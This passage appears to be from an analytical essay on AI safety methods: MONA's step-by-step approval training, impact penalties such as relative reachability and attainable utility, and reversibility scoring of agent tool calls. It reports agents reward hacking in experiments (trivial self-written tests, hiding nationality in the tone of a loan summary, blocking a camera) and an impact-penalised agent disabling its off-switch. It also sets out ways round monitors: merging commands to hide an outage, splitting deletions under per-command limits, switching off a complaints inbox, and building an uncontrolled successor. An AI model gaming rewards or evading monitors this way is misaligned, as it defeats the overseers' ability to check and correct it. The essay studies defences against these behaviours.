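
Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward across steps, so the agent learns to write a check that only counts rows and never has to copy the data carefully. If each step is trained only on its own score, the agent learns to write the thorough check, which has the higher approval score, and then has to copy the data well to pass it. The overseer doesn't need to foresee the cheat. But if both checks had the same approval score, training would favour neither, and the agent would probably keep whichever habit it started with.

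### Approval instead of results

*Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) describes an agent that predicts how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In chess, it plays the move it expects its overseer to rate highest, which may not be the move that wins. The quality of its decisions is therefore limited by its own ability or the overseer's, whichever is lower. The overseer can compensate by thinking about each decision for longer than would be practical for someone doing the job, by using assistants and powerful computers, or by rating smaller decisions. For example, the overseer could rate a chess program's choices of which lines of play to explore, instead of only its final move.

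Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made a broader case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), crediting most of its ideas to Christiano and Uesato. They proposed dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, and judging each by whether it is the right thing to do. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons for this: the results of a decades-long policy arrive too late to train on, and when results are available, a capable system may learn to game the way people measure them.

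*The spectrum* also explains why developers tend to end up training on results anyway. A developer can start by dividing the task sensibly, but training all the parts together on a chosen metric will nearly always improve that metric. With that training, the parts soon stop doing the separate jobs that made them understandable.

### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the training is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead. The method targets *multi-step* reward hacks, which need at least two steps to produce the high return.

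In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in state $s_i$ maximises its own reward plus everything expected to follow:

$$\arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\Big).$$

A MONA agent maximises only

$$\arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big).$$

$r^I$ is the step's immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the job. With a policy-gradient method, the trainer cuts each run into single steps, adds $r^A$ to each step's $r^I$, and trains on the steps as usual.

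If the policy with the highest measured reward relies on cheating, it will still rank highest after adding the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues. MONA is designed to change which policy ranks highest.

Short-sighted training can still produce a capable agent. If $r^A$ equals the expected later reward when an expert takes over after the step, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the expert's policy is optimal, the agent's is too. But these guarantees apply to the measured reward. If an overseer correctly predicted how much reward the row-counting check would bring and approved it for that reason, they would be teaching the agent to cheat. To avoid this, the approval has to reflect what the overseer wants.

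MONA removes only the incentive to set up later gains. The agent still benefits from making its current step look better than it is. It could also cheat over several steps out of habit, or because a step that looks good happens to make a cheat possible.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems to improve much.

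Ordinary training taught the agent to write easy tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests, while MONA agents scored higher on a separate set of good tests. The step scores were identical for both methods, so the difference came from whether training also credited the tests with the reward for the code. Nobody rewarded good coverage, so MONA probably didn't teach the agent to write thorough tests, but only avoided teaching it to write bad ones.

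In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. In this artificial dataset, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

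The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4. It had learned to describe similar finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and to use that tone when deciding. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on the applications didn't affect its performance.

The third experiment used a 4×4 grid where an agent can push two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

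Here the researchers could vary the *horizon*, the number of moves ahead that the agent optimises, from one move to the full 50-move run. They calculated the approval from a policy that does the task properly, and sometimes added random noise to it. With no noise and a horizon of one move, the agent did the task as intended. Cheating became more common as the horizon grew. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without cheating at some horizons.

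MONA also worked on an agent that had already learned to cheat. When a neural-network agent that always cheated continued training with MONA, it unlearned the cheat in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. Changing the incentive was therefore enough, and MONA didn't have to keep the agent from discovering the cheat.

These experiments give little evidence of how much MONA reduces honest performance. Ordinary agents earned more measured reward than MONA agents, but the extra reward came from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to miss good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, and none of the tasks had such a strategy. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a blunder. They advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, in which developers could still mostly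 detect and correct cheating.

### How large should a step be?

When every action shares the final reward, grouping tokens into turns or turns into plans doesn't change the average update. With MONA, this grouping can change what the agent learns, because rewards from later steps don't affect the training of earlier ones. If writing the check and moving the data count as one step, the agent again compares 1.4 with 1.7 and learns to count rows. If one step covers the whole run and receives the final reward, MONA is the same as ordinary outcome training and no longer prevents multi-step cheating.

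(An overseer could instead approve a written plan before anyone carries it out. That approval wouldn't depend on results, but a cheat contained in the plan would only have to look good once.)

If each token is a step, the overseer has almost nothing to judge. After the first word of a delete command, nobody can tell whether the agent will delete the original table or a temporary file. An overseer who knew the exact value of every token could still train the agent well, but a real one would have to guess the rest of the command. More fundamentally, Christiano pointed out that a program can't check whether its overseer would approve of moving data from one register to another, because the check would itself require moving data between registers.

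The practical advice is to use the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, while staying safely below the size at which a step could do unacceptable harm. In a discussion of a post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, Shah said that if each action is as small as clicking a button, a step should contain perhaps 100 actions. Their case for MONA assumes that single steps are easier to judge than long sequences and that cheating within one step is usually less dangerous. A single step gives the agent fewer options and less opportunity to interfere with how people evaluate its later work. For highly capable agents, however, the safe step size is unknown and could be very small.

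The language-model experiments don't test this advice because the step size never varied. Each run had two steps, and each step was one complete output of up to 4,096 tokens. One output was enough for some cheats. In some cases the agent wrote code with a separate rule for each test, but the penalty for long code meant this brought no net gain in reward.

The grid experiment comes closer, because a longer horizon works much like a larger step. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera instead of one, it could use a longer horizon without cheating. The safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the cheat takes, which a trainer won't know in advance for a real task. An agent with a longer horizon also doesn't always earn more. In one small constructed example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

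### Can useful steps be small enough to judge?

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) examines a version of the idea that Byrnes learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Shah later confirmed that MONA is the same idea. Byrnes agrees that the idea solves the narrow problem of training gradually strengthening harmful behaviour that nobody notices. But he doubts that an agent trained this way could do anything significant.

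Byrnes's main concern is that the overseer knows less about the project than the agent does. Suppose an agent designing an airplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. The overseer can't tell whether this is an excellent question without understanding much of the design so far. To guide the agent, the overseer has to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look similar. He thinks this could take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

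Gathering information is especially hard to reward. An agent may say it needs to buy a copy of a safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, when it already knows the rule. Training rewards requests that seem useful to the overseer, whether or not the agent learns anything new from them.

Byrnes also sees a dilemma in how much thinking a step allows. If the agent can think for an hour before each proposal, training encourages it to plan, invent strategies and predict what its overseer will approve. It might then develop long-term goals of its own and act on them later. He doesn't worry about this if each step allows very little thinking, but then he doubts the agent can do much useful work.

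Karnofsky answers in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies* that he only hopes an agent may not develop unintended behaviour if training doesn't specifically reinforce it, even when the agent's steps are large enough for dangerous planning. On this view, a step can include hours of thinking, as long as the agent can't affect the outside world during that time and the overseer can judge the resulting proposal. This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma about thinking time, but it doesn't solve the problem of the overseer's lack of knowledge.

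Farquhar and colleagues partly address that problem. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and an overseer can spend far more effort on training decisions than would be practical during normal use. They suggest asking the agent to explain its proposal, commissioning a research team, or setting up a prediction market, where people bet on how the proposal would turn out. However, explanations give the agent another way to make a bad step look good. Shah adds that small mistakes needn't ruin a job. An overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page can approve going back at the next step.

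None of this shows that an overseer could guide a long engineering project. The noisy approval in the grid experiment is weak evidence because the noise was random, while an overseer who lacks the agent's knowledge would consistently undervalue steps whose usefulness only the agent can see. In the language-model tasks, the agent had no long project history that the overseer lacked. Byrnes limits his argument to a kind of future AI that learns somewhat like a human brain, and says it may not hold for language models. I think his objection is strongest for long projects, where an agent learns a great deal that nobody else reads.

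### When results influence approval

MONA's protection depends on the overseer approving each step without seeing its later results. Farquhar and colleagues removed this condition in the loan task by having a fixed model make a decision from each summary and using the reward for that decision as approval of the summary. The agent still learned from one step at a time, but it began to reveal nationality through its tone again because the fixed model responded to that tone.

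Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out scoring a step by its continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* does. If the measure of success rewards cheating, such scores also reward the steps that prepare for it.

Results can also influence approval less directly. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at nationality and predict a high reward, so the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. An overseer who learns from past runs could make a similar mistake and start to approve of row-counting checks because migrations with those checks keep getting the best scores.

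Some feedback from results may still be worth the risk. For agents that use a computer, Shah would let the overseer see what happens immediately after an action, which should prevent many silly mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves and approves only steps that would help. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real result and calculates the same rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning.

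*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested a learned form of approval on the grid task. One simple classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted cheating, and the agent was rewarded for the difference between their predictions. The first two columns below come from data that the original researchers released, and the third is Heath's best run.

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
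|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

Cheating didn't return with the learned approval, but the agent also rarely completed the task, so it had little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might lead to better performance, more cheating or both. The classifiers also had to be trained on examples of cheating, whereas MONA is meant for cheating that the overseer can't recognise.

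## Does an agent's measured impact depend on how its actions are divided?

The database agent earns its reward if all the records arrive, even if customers lose access to them on the way. A designer could add a rule about access, but the agent could do many other kinds of damage, and nobody can list them all. An *impact penalty* is a more general remedy, which lowers the agent's reward by an amount that grows with how much it changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

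$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is a *baseline* state that the designer compares the world with, $d$ measures how far the world is from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that distance. The penalty should be small enough that an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs, but large enough that it walks around a vase to avoid breaking it.

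The obvious baseline for measuring impact is the world as the agent found it, but this gives the agent a reason to stop anyone else from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline often took the dish off the belt to keep it from being eaten. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the meal doesn't add to the agent's measured impact. The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and takes the agent's earlier actions as given.

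The two inaction baselines give different totals for the database run. The table uses the difference in data availability as the distance, with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, and assumes that nobody else changes the data.

| Turn | Availability afterwards | Compared with never having acted | Compared with doing nothing this turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Load | 1 | 0 | 1 |
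| Check | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 2 |

In the last column, loading the copy is penalized as much as deleting the original, because customers would still have no access if the agent didn't load it. An agent that deleted the table and then stopped would have a total penalty of 1, so the task reward would be its only incentive to finish. With the inaction baseline from the start, the same agent would receive a penalty of 1 for every turn the outage lasted.

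### Measuring what remains possible

Availability is a single number that suits this example. More general measures look at how an action affects what the agent could still achieve. *Relative reachability* starts from a function $R(x;y)$, which is 1 if the agent is already in state $y$, lower if getting there from $x$ takes more steps, and 0 if $y$ is out of reach. The distance is the average loss of reachability over all states $x$:

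$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

A simpler measure would penalize an agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline. But then breaking one vase would get the same penalty as breaking a hundred, since either makes a return impossible. In another test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. It could push the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it could still be moved. Neither choice let the agent return to the exact starting state, so the simpler measure penalized both equally. Relative reachability penalized the corner more, because a box in a corner puts many more states out of reach.

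*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, define the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $Q_i$ is the best return the agent could then get on auxiliary goal $i$. They divide this by a scale, multiply it by a weight, and subtract it from the task reward. The goals don't need to resemble anything people care about. In their small test environments, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so that an agent can't avoid being shut down for free.

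An earlier version of AUP, in Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), assumes that after the action the agent does nothing for the rest of the period its plan covers, and only then pursues the auxiliary goals as well as it can. The published formula assumes that the agent pursues them from the next step.

This difference mattered in a test with an off-switch. The agent would be shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. Under the published formula, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step was only 1, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it at the next step. If the formula had compared disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty would have been 250 at the experiments' discount rate of 0.996. The agent trained with the one-step formula disabled the switch. A planning version that did nothing until the ninth step and then measured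 its prospects did not disable it.

### Splitting an action never lowers the total

Turner argues that the penalty doesn't become too lenient when every action is tiny, even though each action might seem to have almost no impact. The reason given is the triangle inequality, by which going from one place to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

Let $v_k$ be how well the agent could do on one auxiliary goal after carrying out the first $k$ actions of its plan and doing nothing for the rest of it. In the 2018 version, the penalty for action $k$ is $|v_k - v_{k-1}|$, and

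$$|v_n - v_0| \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} |v_k - v_{k-1}|.$$

The left side is the penalty if the whole plan counts as one action, and the right side is the total if it counts as $n$ actions. Splitting an action adds a stop along the route, so the total can't fall. The inequality holds for every auxiliary goal and therefore for their sum. Turner measures penalties in units of a very small action, such as making one paperclip. That unit remains a single action however finely he divides time, so he concludes that the scaled penalty can't fall either. His later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that a closely related distance between states is a metric, so it obeys the triangle inequality.

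The totals below, from the database run, show the effect that grouping can have. Each is the sum of the changes in availability from one boundary to the next.

| Grouping | Availability at the boundaries | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (copy), (delete), (load), (check) | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| (copy), (delete, load), (check) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (copy, delete), (load, check) | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| (copy, delete, load, check) | 1, 1 | 0 |

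The score depends only on whether deleting and loading are in separate actions. Of the eight ways to group four consecutive turns, the four that separate them score 2 and the others score 0. The number of actions is a poor guide to the score, since three actions can score 0 while two score 2. This is consistent with the inequality, which only compares a grouping with finer divisions of itself.

An agent therefore can't reduce this penalty by splitting its work, but it may be able to reduce it by combining steps. If it puts the delete and load commands into one script, a monitor that checks the database only between tool calls will miss the outage. The evaluator, rather than the agent, should choose when to measure impact.

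The guarantee also depends on each comparison assuming that the agent does nothing until the end of the plan, because otherwise a comparison might not start where the previous one ended. Under the published one-step formula, splitting can lower the total penalty. Suppose the copy is in a temporary folder that the system will clear at the end of the turn after the deletion. When the agent deletes the original, it could still load the copy on the next turn, so its ability to serve customers is intact and the penalty is 0. On the next turn, the agent does nothing, which always has a penalty of 0, and the system clears the folder. The records are gone, but the total penalty is 0. If "delete, then wait a turn" had been a single action, its penalty would have been 1. The 2018 version gives the deletion a penalty of 1 in either case.

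### Could the total be the same for every grouping?

Turner reports that some people wanted a penalty that doesn't depend on the size of the actions. One way is to compare the whole plan with doing nothing and penalise only the difference. He objects that an agent penalised this way would be inconsistent over time, because partway through the plan it could judge the remaining steps differently from when it chose them.

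Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe another approach, a 2022 penalty by Griffin and colleagues that penalizes each step by the *change* in distance from the baseline, $\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t$. Without discounting, the four turns of the migration score 0, +1, −1 and 0, which add up to 0 however the turns are grouped. The terms cancel as they do in the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, so the total depends only on the final state and the outage has no effect on it.

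If an impact measure scores each action only by the states before and after it, and gives the same total however the actions are grouped, it will miss harm that is undone before the run ends. The total must equal the score of the whole run taken as one action, which depends only on the run's first and last states. A designer who cares about temporary harm therefore has to measure it during actions as well as between them. For example, a monitor could count the minutes in which customers had no access. A ten-minute outage would then count as ten minutes whether the agent used one script or four commands.

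### Checking that each action helps

A capable agent might also look for ways to keep the measured penalty low without reducing its real impact. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several, including arranging something in advance to soften the penalty for a high-impact step, hiding what the agent did so that people don't react, and delaying the consequences until after the measurement ends.

Turner proposes *intent verification* as a defence. An agent working towards a goal should only take actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Any other action gets a penalty large enough to rule it out. Suppose the migration agent expects an outage to cause a flood of complaints, so it first turns off the complaints inbox. This step doesn't make the migration more attainable, so it gets the penalty.

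The test works only if the actions are small. If the agent turns off the inbox and copies the table in a single command, the command raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7 and passes. Turner gives "go to the store and buy food" as an example of a large action that could hide an unhelpful part. Similarly, the early deletion lowers the chance of success and fails on its own, but copying and deleting pass as a single action.

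When actions can't be made small, Turner suggested comparing the agent's choices with those of an agent that pursues the goal without a penalty. The first agent would follow the second's plan until it became too impactful. Turner expected every trick on the list to include at least one useless step at a fine enough scale, but he offered no proof or experiment. Very small actions also create the problem Baird found. Their values may differ by less than the critic's error, so the test could reject useful actions and accept useless ones.

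Dividing the work between *agents* may also avoid the penalty. Turner thought an agent would be penalized about as much for creating a powerful successor as for becoming powerful itself, but Naiff and Goel cite a later argument by Armstrong that it may not be. AUP measures what the original agent can achieve, so that agent could build a second agent that it doesn't control and let the second one gain power. This gets around limits on gaining abilities but not limits on losing them.

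### The jump and the door

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after each action. If the agent jumps, the calculation includes the take-off but not the planned landing. In the migration, the deletion counts as a lasting loss of access even though the agent intends to load the copy on the next turn.

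Agents with such a penalty will avoid any plan that would be harmful if they stopped halfway. In one of Turner's tests, the agent had to cross the path of a moving dog. The agent waited to cross until near the end of its plan, when it no longer had to count the effect of standing still in the dog's way. Turner left open how to treat low-impact plans that begin with a high-impact step.

This caution has some value because people may need to switch an agent off in the middle of a job, and an agent that avoids dangerous halfway points is safer to interrupt. In the migration, the penalty also encourages better engineering. If the agent copies, loads and checks before it deletes, customers never lose access and the total is 0, compared with 2 for the original order. Measuring the whole run as one action would give 0 for both orders. The jump is a stronger objection because the agent can't safely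 stop in the air, so the penalty can only discourage jumping.

Comparing an agent's actions with doing nothing can also make harm look smaller. On a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent driving that car receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have caused that damage anyway.

A second objection concerns harm that the agent could still prevent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to leave the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Because the stepwise penalty includes predicted effects, it counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break if it did nothing, so leaving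 the door open adds no further penalty. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, closing the door adds to it, just as loading the copy does in the migration. With the inaction baseline from the start, the agent has a reason to close the door because the vase would still be intact if the agent had never acted.

### Why designers chose stepwise comparison anyway

Another vase example, this time on a conveyor belt, supports stepwise comparison. The vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Under an inaction baseline from the start, the agent is compared with a world where the vase broke, so it keeps being penalized while the real vase is intact. It can avoid further penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. With stepwise comparison, the agent is penalized only once for the rescue and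 has no reason to undo it.

| Baseline | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | The agent may rescue the vase and then let it break | The agent has a reason to close the door |
| Stepwise inaction | The agent leaves the rescued vase alone | The agent has no reason to close the door |

In Krakovna and colleagues' belt experiments, the agent kept the vase safe under every penalty that used the stepwise baseline, but put it back on the belt under most of those that used inaction from the start. One exception was a version of relative reachability that ignored how long it takes to reach a state and counted only losses of reachability. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible, so this version didn't penalise it, and the agent had no penalty to remove by putting the vase back.

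Turner and colleagues tested variants of AUP on five small grids. All the variants below passed two of the tests, which involved a crate and a person in the agent's way, but they differed on the other three. In the last of those three, the agent should not stop a moving pallet from reaching a person.

| Variant | Leaves rescued vase alone | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
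| Stepwise, doing nothing until step 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise, without waiting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise, counting only losses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction from the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | No | No |

The full stepwise version was the only one that passed every test, but none of the grids included a case like the open door. The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, who by then preferred a baseline of inaction from the start, left out the vase on the belt. Each team's results therefore support its own choice, but neither team tested that choice on the other's main example.

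Krakovna and colleagues proposed solving the belt problem through the task reward. If the agent earns a reward for every step in which the vase is intact, it loses reward by letting the vase break. Lindner and colleagues see three difficulties with this. A reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing its work might also lead it to ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no single finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being shut down.

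They consider the problem unsolved, but suggest a distinction based on cause and effect. An agent should be free to undo what it did on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but not the effects of reaching the goal, such as the vase staying intact. In the migration, it should restore access but not move the records back. This seems right for both examples, but the designer would need a causal model of the task, and many tasks don't have a clear goal state to build one around.

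### What happens after the action?

The impact of a single action, like a value in reinforcement learning, often isn't well defined until someone specifies what happens next. Suppose the migration agent has just deleted the original table and has a 0.9 probability of loading the copy. If it had left the table alone, availability would have stayed at 1.

| Assumed continuation | Expected availability | Cost of the deletion |
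|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The agent does what it would in fact do | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The agent does the best it can | 1 | 0 |

These are answers to different questions. The first matters to someone who may have to switch the agent off, the second to someone who wants to predict the result, and the third to someone who wants to know whether the damage can be repaired.

Lindner and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent follows its current policy, so that a planned landing counts as part of the jump. But the score then depends on how well someone can predict the agent. If training made the agent less reliable, so that it loaded the copy only half the time, the same delete command would score 0.5. If the agent made the prediction itself and put its own reliability at 0.99, the command would score 0.01, however reliable the agent actually was.

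Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent commits to a policy for a fixed window of steps, and the penalty compares the result with doing nothing over the same window. The agent could then open a door and close it within one window without being penalized. But the penalty still depends on where the windows begin and end. With two-turn windows, the migration's penalty is 2 if a window ends just after the deletion and 0 if the deletion and the loading fall in the same window. Naiff and Goel think that letting an agent undo its recent actions is mostly harmless, but that undoing old ones could do serious damage because other people may have made plans around them.

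### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a similar dispute about which actions are right. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Jackson and Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, though he could. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declined, someone else would review the book.

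*Actualists*, such as Jackson and Pargetter, judge an action by what would actually follow, so they say he should decline. *Possibilists* judge it by the best he could go on to do, so they say he should accept. Possibilism can therefore recommend the first step towards the worst outcome. Actualism has the awkward result that his laziness excuses him from a job he could do well.

The actualist verdict depends on whether actions are evaluated together or separately. Jackson and Pargetter hold that Professor Procrastinate ought to *accept and write*, since he can do both and the result would be best, but also that he ought not to accept. The verdict on the pair doesn't settle the verdict on its first action, just as (delete, load) can have a measured impact of 0 while deletion alone has an impact of 1.

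In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011) and *Opting for the Best* (2019), Portmore evaluates whole courses of action first, then counts a single act as permissible if it belongs to a permissible course. The only eligible courses are those the person can secure now, meaning that some intention he could form now would lead him to carry them out. Professor Procrastinate should therefore accept if a firm resolution today would get the review written. If no resolution would, he can't secure the course of accepting and writing, so he should decline.

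For the deletion, an actualist would use the table's value of 0.1, and a possibilist would use 0. Using the value of 1 is like judging Procrastinate's acceptance as if he would never do anything again, which neither position does. A designer can still make that assumption as a precaution without believing it.

Portmore's condition suggests when it is reasonable to treat several commands as one action. Some database software can guarantee that either all the changes in a group take effect together or none do. If this guarantee covers the deletion and the loading, nobody can interrupt the agent between them and customers never lose access, so a score of 0 for the pair is correct. If the agent merely intends to load the copy next, the deletion may happen without the loading.

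### Splitting a project to avoid review

Environmental law has the opposite problem: splitting a project can keep its impact from being assessed. A 1985 European directive required an assessment before the start of any project likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland used size thresholds to decide which projects needed one. Peat extraction, for example, needed an assessment only if it covered at least 50 hectares.

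In case C-392/96, *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled against these thresholds because they took account of a project's size but not its nature and location. Even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. The thresholds also ignored the cumulative effect of several projects, so all projects of a certain type could escape assessment even if they had a significant effect together. The court held that developers must not be able to get around the directive by splitting projects.

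Splitting an action can evade a threshold because everything below the threshold counts as zero. Five peat sites of 40 hectares each need no assessment under a 50-hectare rule, although together they cover 200 hectares. Turner's inequality prevents this kind of evasion when impact is added up across actions, but not when the limit applies to each action separately. If a system blocks any command that deletes more than 1,000 records, an agent can still delete 90,000 in 100 commands of 900, which a limit on the running total would prevent.

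A cumulative assessment that compares only the starting and final states misses temporary harm, as the coarse groupings above do. Adding up the impact of each small step includes both temporary and lasting harm, but it also counts every reversal as further impact. An agent that moves a file back and forth ten times accumulates a large total even though the file ends up where it started.

### Scoring tool calls

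Recent work on language-model agents mostly examines whether someone could undo a particular tool call, and rarely calculates reachability or attainable utility over every possible state. Many tools now have labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are advisory under the standard that defines them.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known cost, hard to recover from, and irreversible. The class can depend on a call's arguments and on what someone did beforehand. An edit to a private file may count as restorable if the system has saved the earlier version and confirmed the save. An action's score can therefore depend on earlier steps as well as later ones. The classes are still drafts. When one of the two researchers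 reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the existing labels.

An agent can return to the starting state and still cause a loss. In their experiments, an agent created a database table, another user added a row, and the agent then undid its work by removing the table. The database looked as it had before the agent acted, but the other user's row was gone. Comparing the starting and final states would give a penalty of 0. Comparing against the stepwise baseline would reveal the loss, because the row would still exist if the agent had done nothing at the last step.

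Some risks only appear when calls are combined. Reading a private file changes nothing and fetching a web page looks harmless, but together they can leak the file's contents through the web address. Waghmare and Sufi's system therefore reclassifies a call as irreversible if it can send data out and the agent has already read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rule flagged all 29 of those actions, while a rule that only separated reading from writing flagged 18. Their rule caught the other 11 only because it treated web requests as possible leaks. This is consistent with the triangle inequality, which assumes that the state includes everything relevant, including what the agent has read, which a fixed label for each tool leaves out.

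Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each call a score from 0 for irreversible to 1 for fully reversible, based on a hand-written list of which tools can undo which others. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\text{sequence}) = \min_i \phi_i.$$

This minimum is the same for every grouping as long as each call keeps its own score, but it doesn't reflect how small risks accumulate. The system blocks anything that scores below 0.80, so ten calls that each score 0.85 pass together. If each score were the independent chance of undoing that call, the chance of undoing all ten would be about 20%.

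Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average task reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the reward for the model that had done best without POLAR fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The reward measures whether the agent completed its task, so these results don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

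Other proposals score whole tasks or long periods. *Revisable by Design* (2026) assigns each action a reversibility class and each task a ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the task's tools and is available before the agent starts. If such a ratio counts actions, splitting the harmless ones into more calls would make the task look safer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to other scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The meaning of such a rate also depends on its unit. If each run lasts 64 turns, one bad outcome per 1,000 turns is about one in every 16 runs.

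## Do overseers judge single actions and whole plans differently?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users to approve a single action, such as a shell command, or a plan for a whole job. Users reject 3% of the single actions but 39% of the plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many people approve single actions by reflex and review plans more carefully.

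The difference could also arise if people looked equally carefully at both. A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is reason enough to reject it. Suppose a user objects to each part of a plan with a probability of 3%, independently of the other parts. With 16 parts, the chance of rejecting the plan is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 0.39.$$

Most single commands in a coding session are also harmless, so even a careful reviewer might reject very few.

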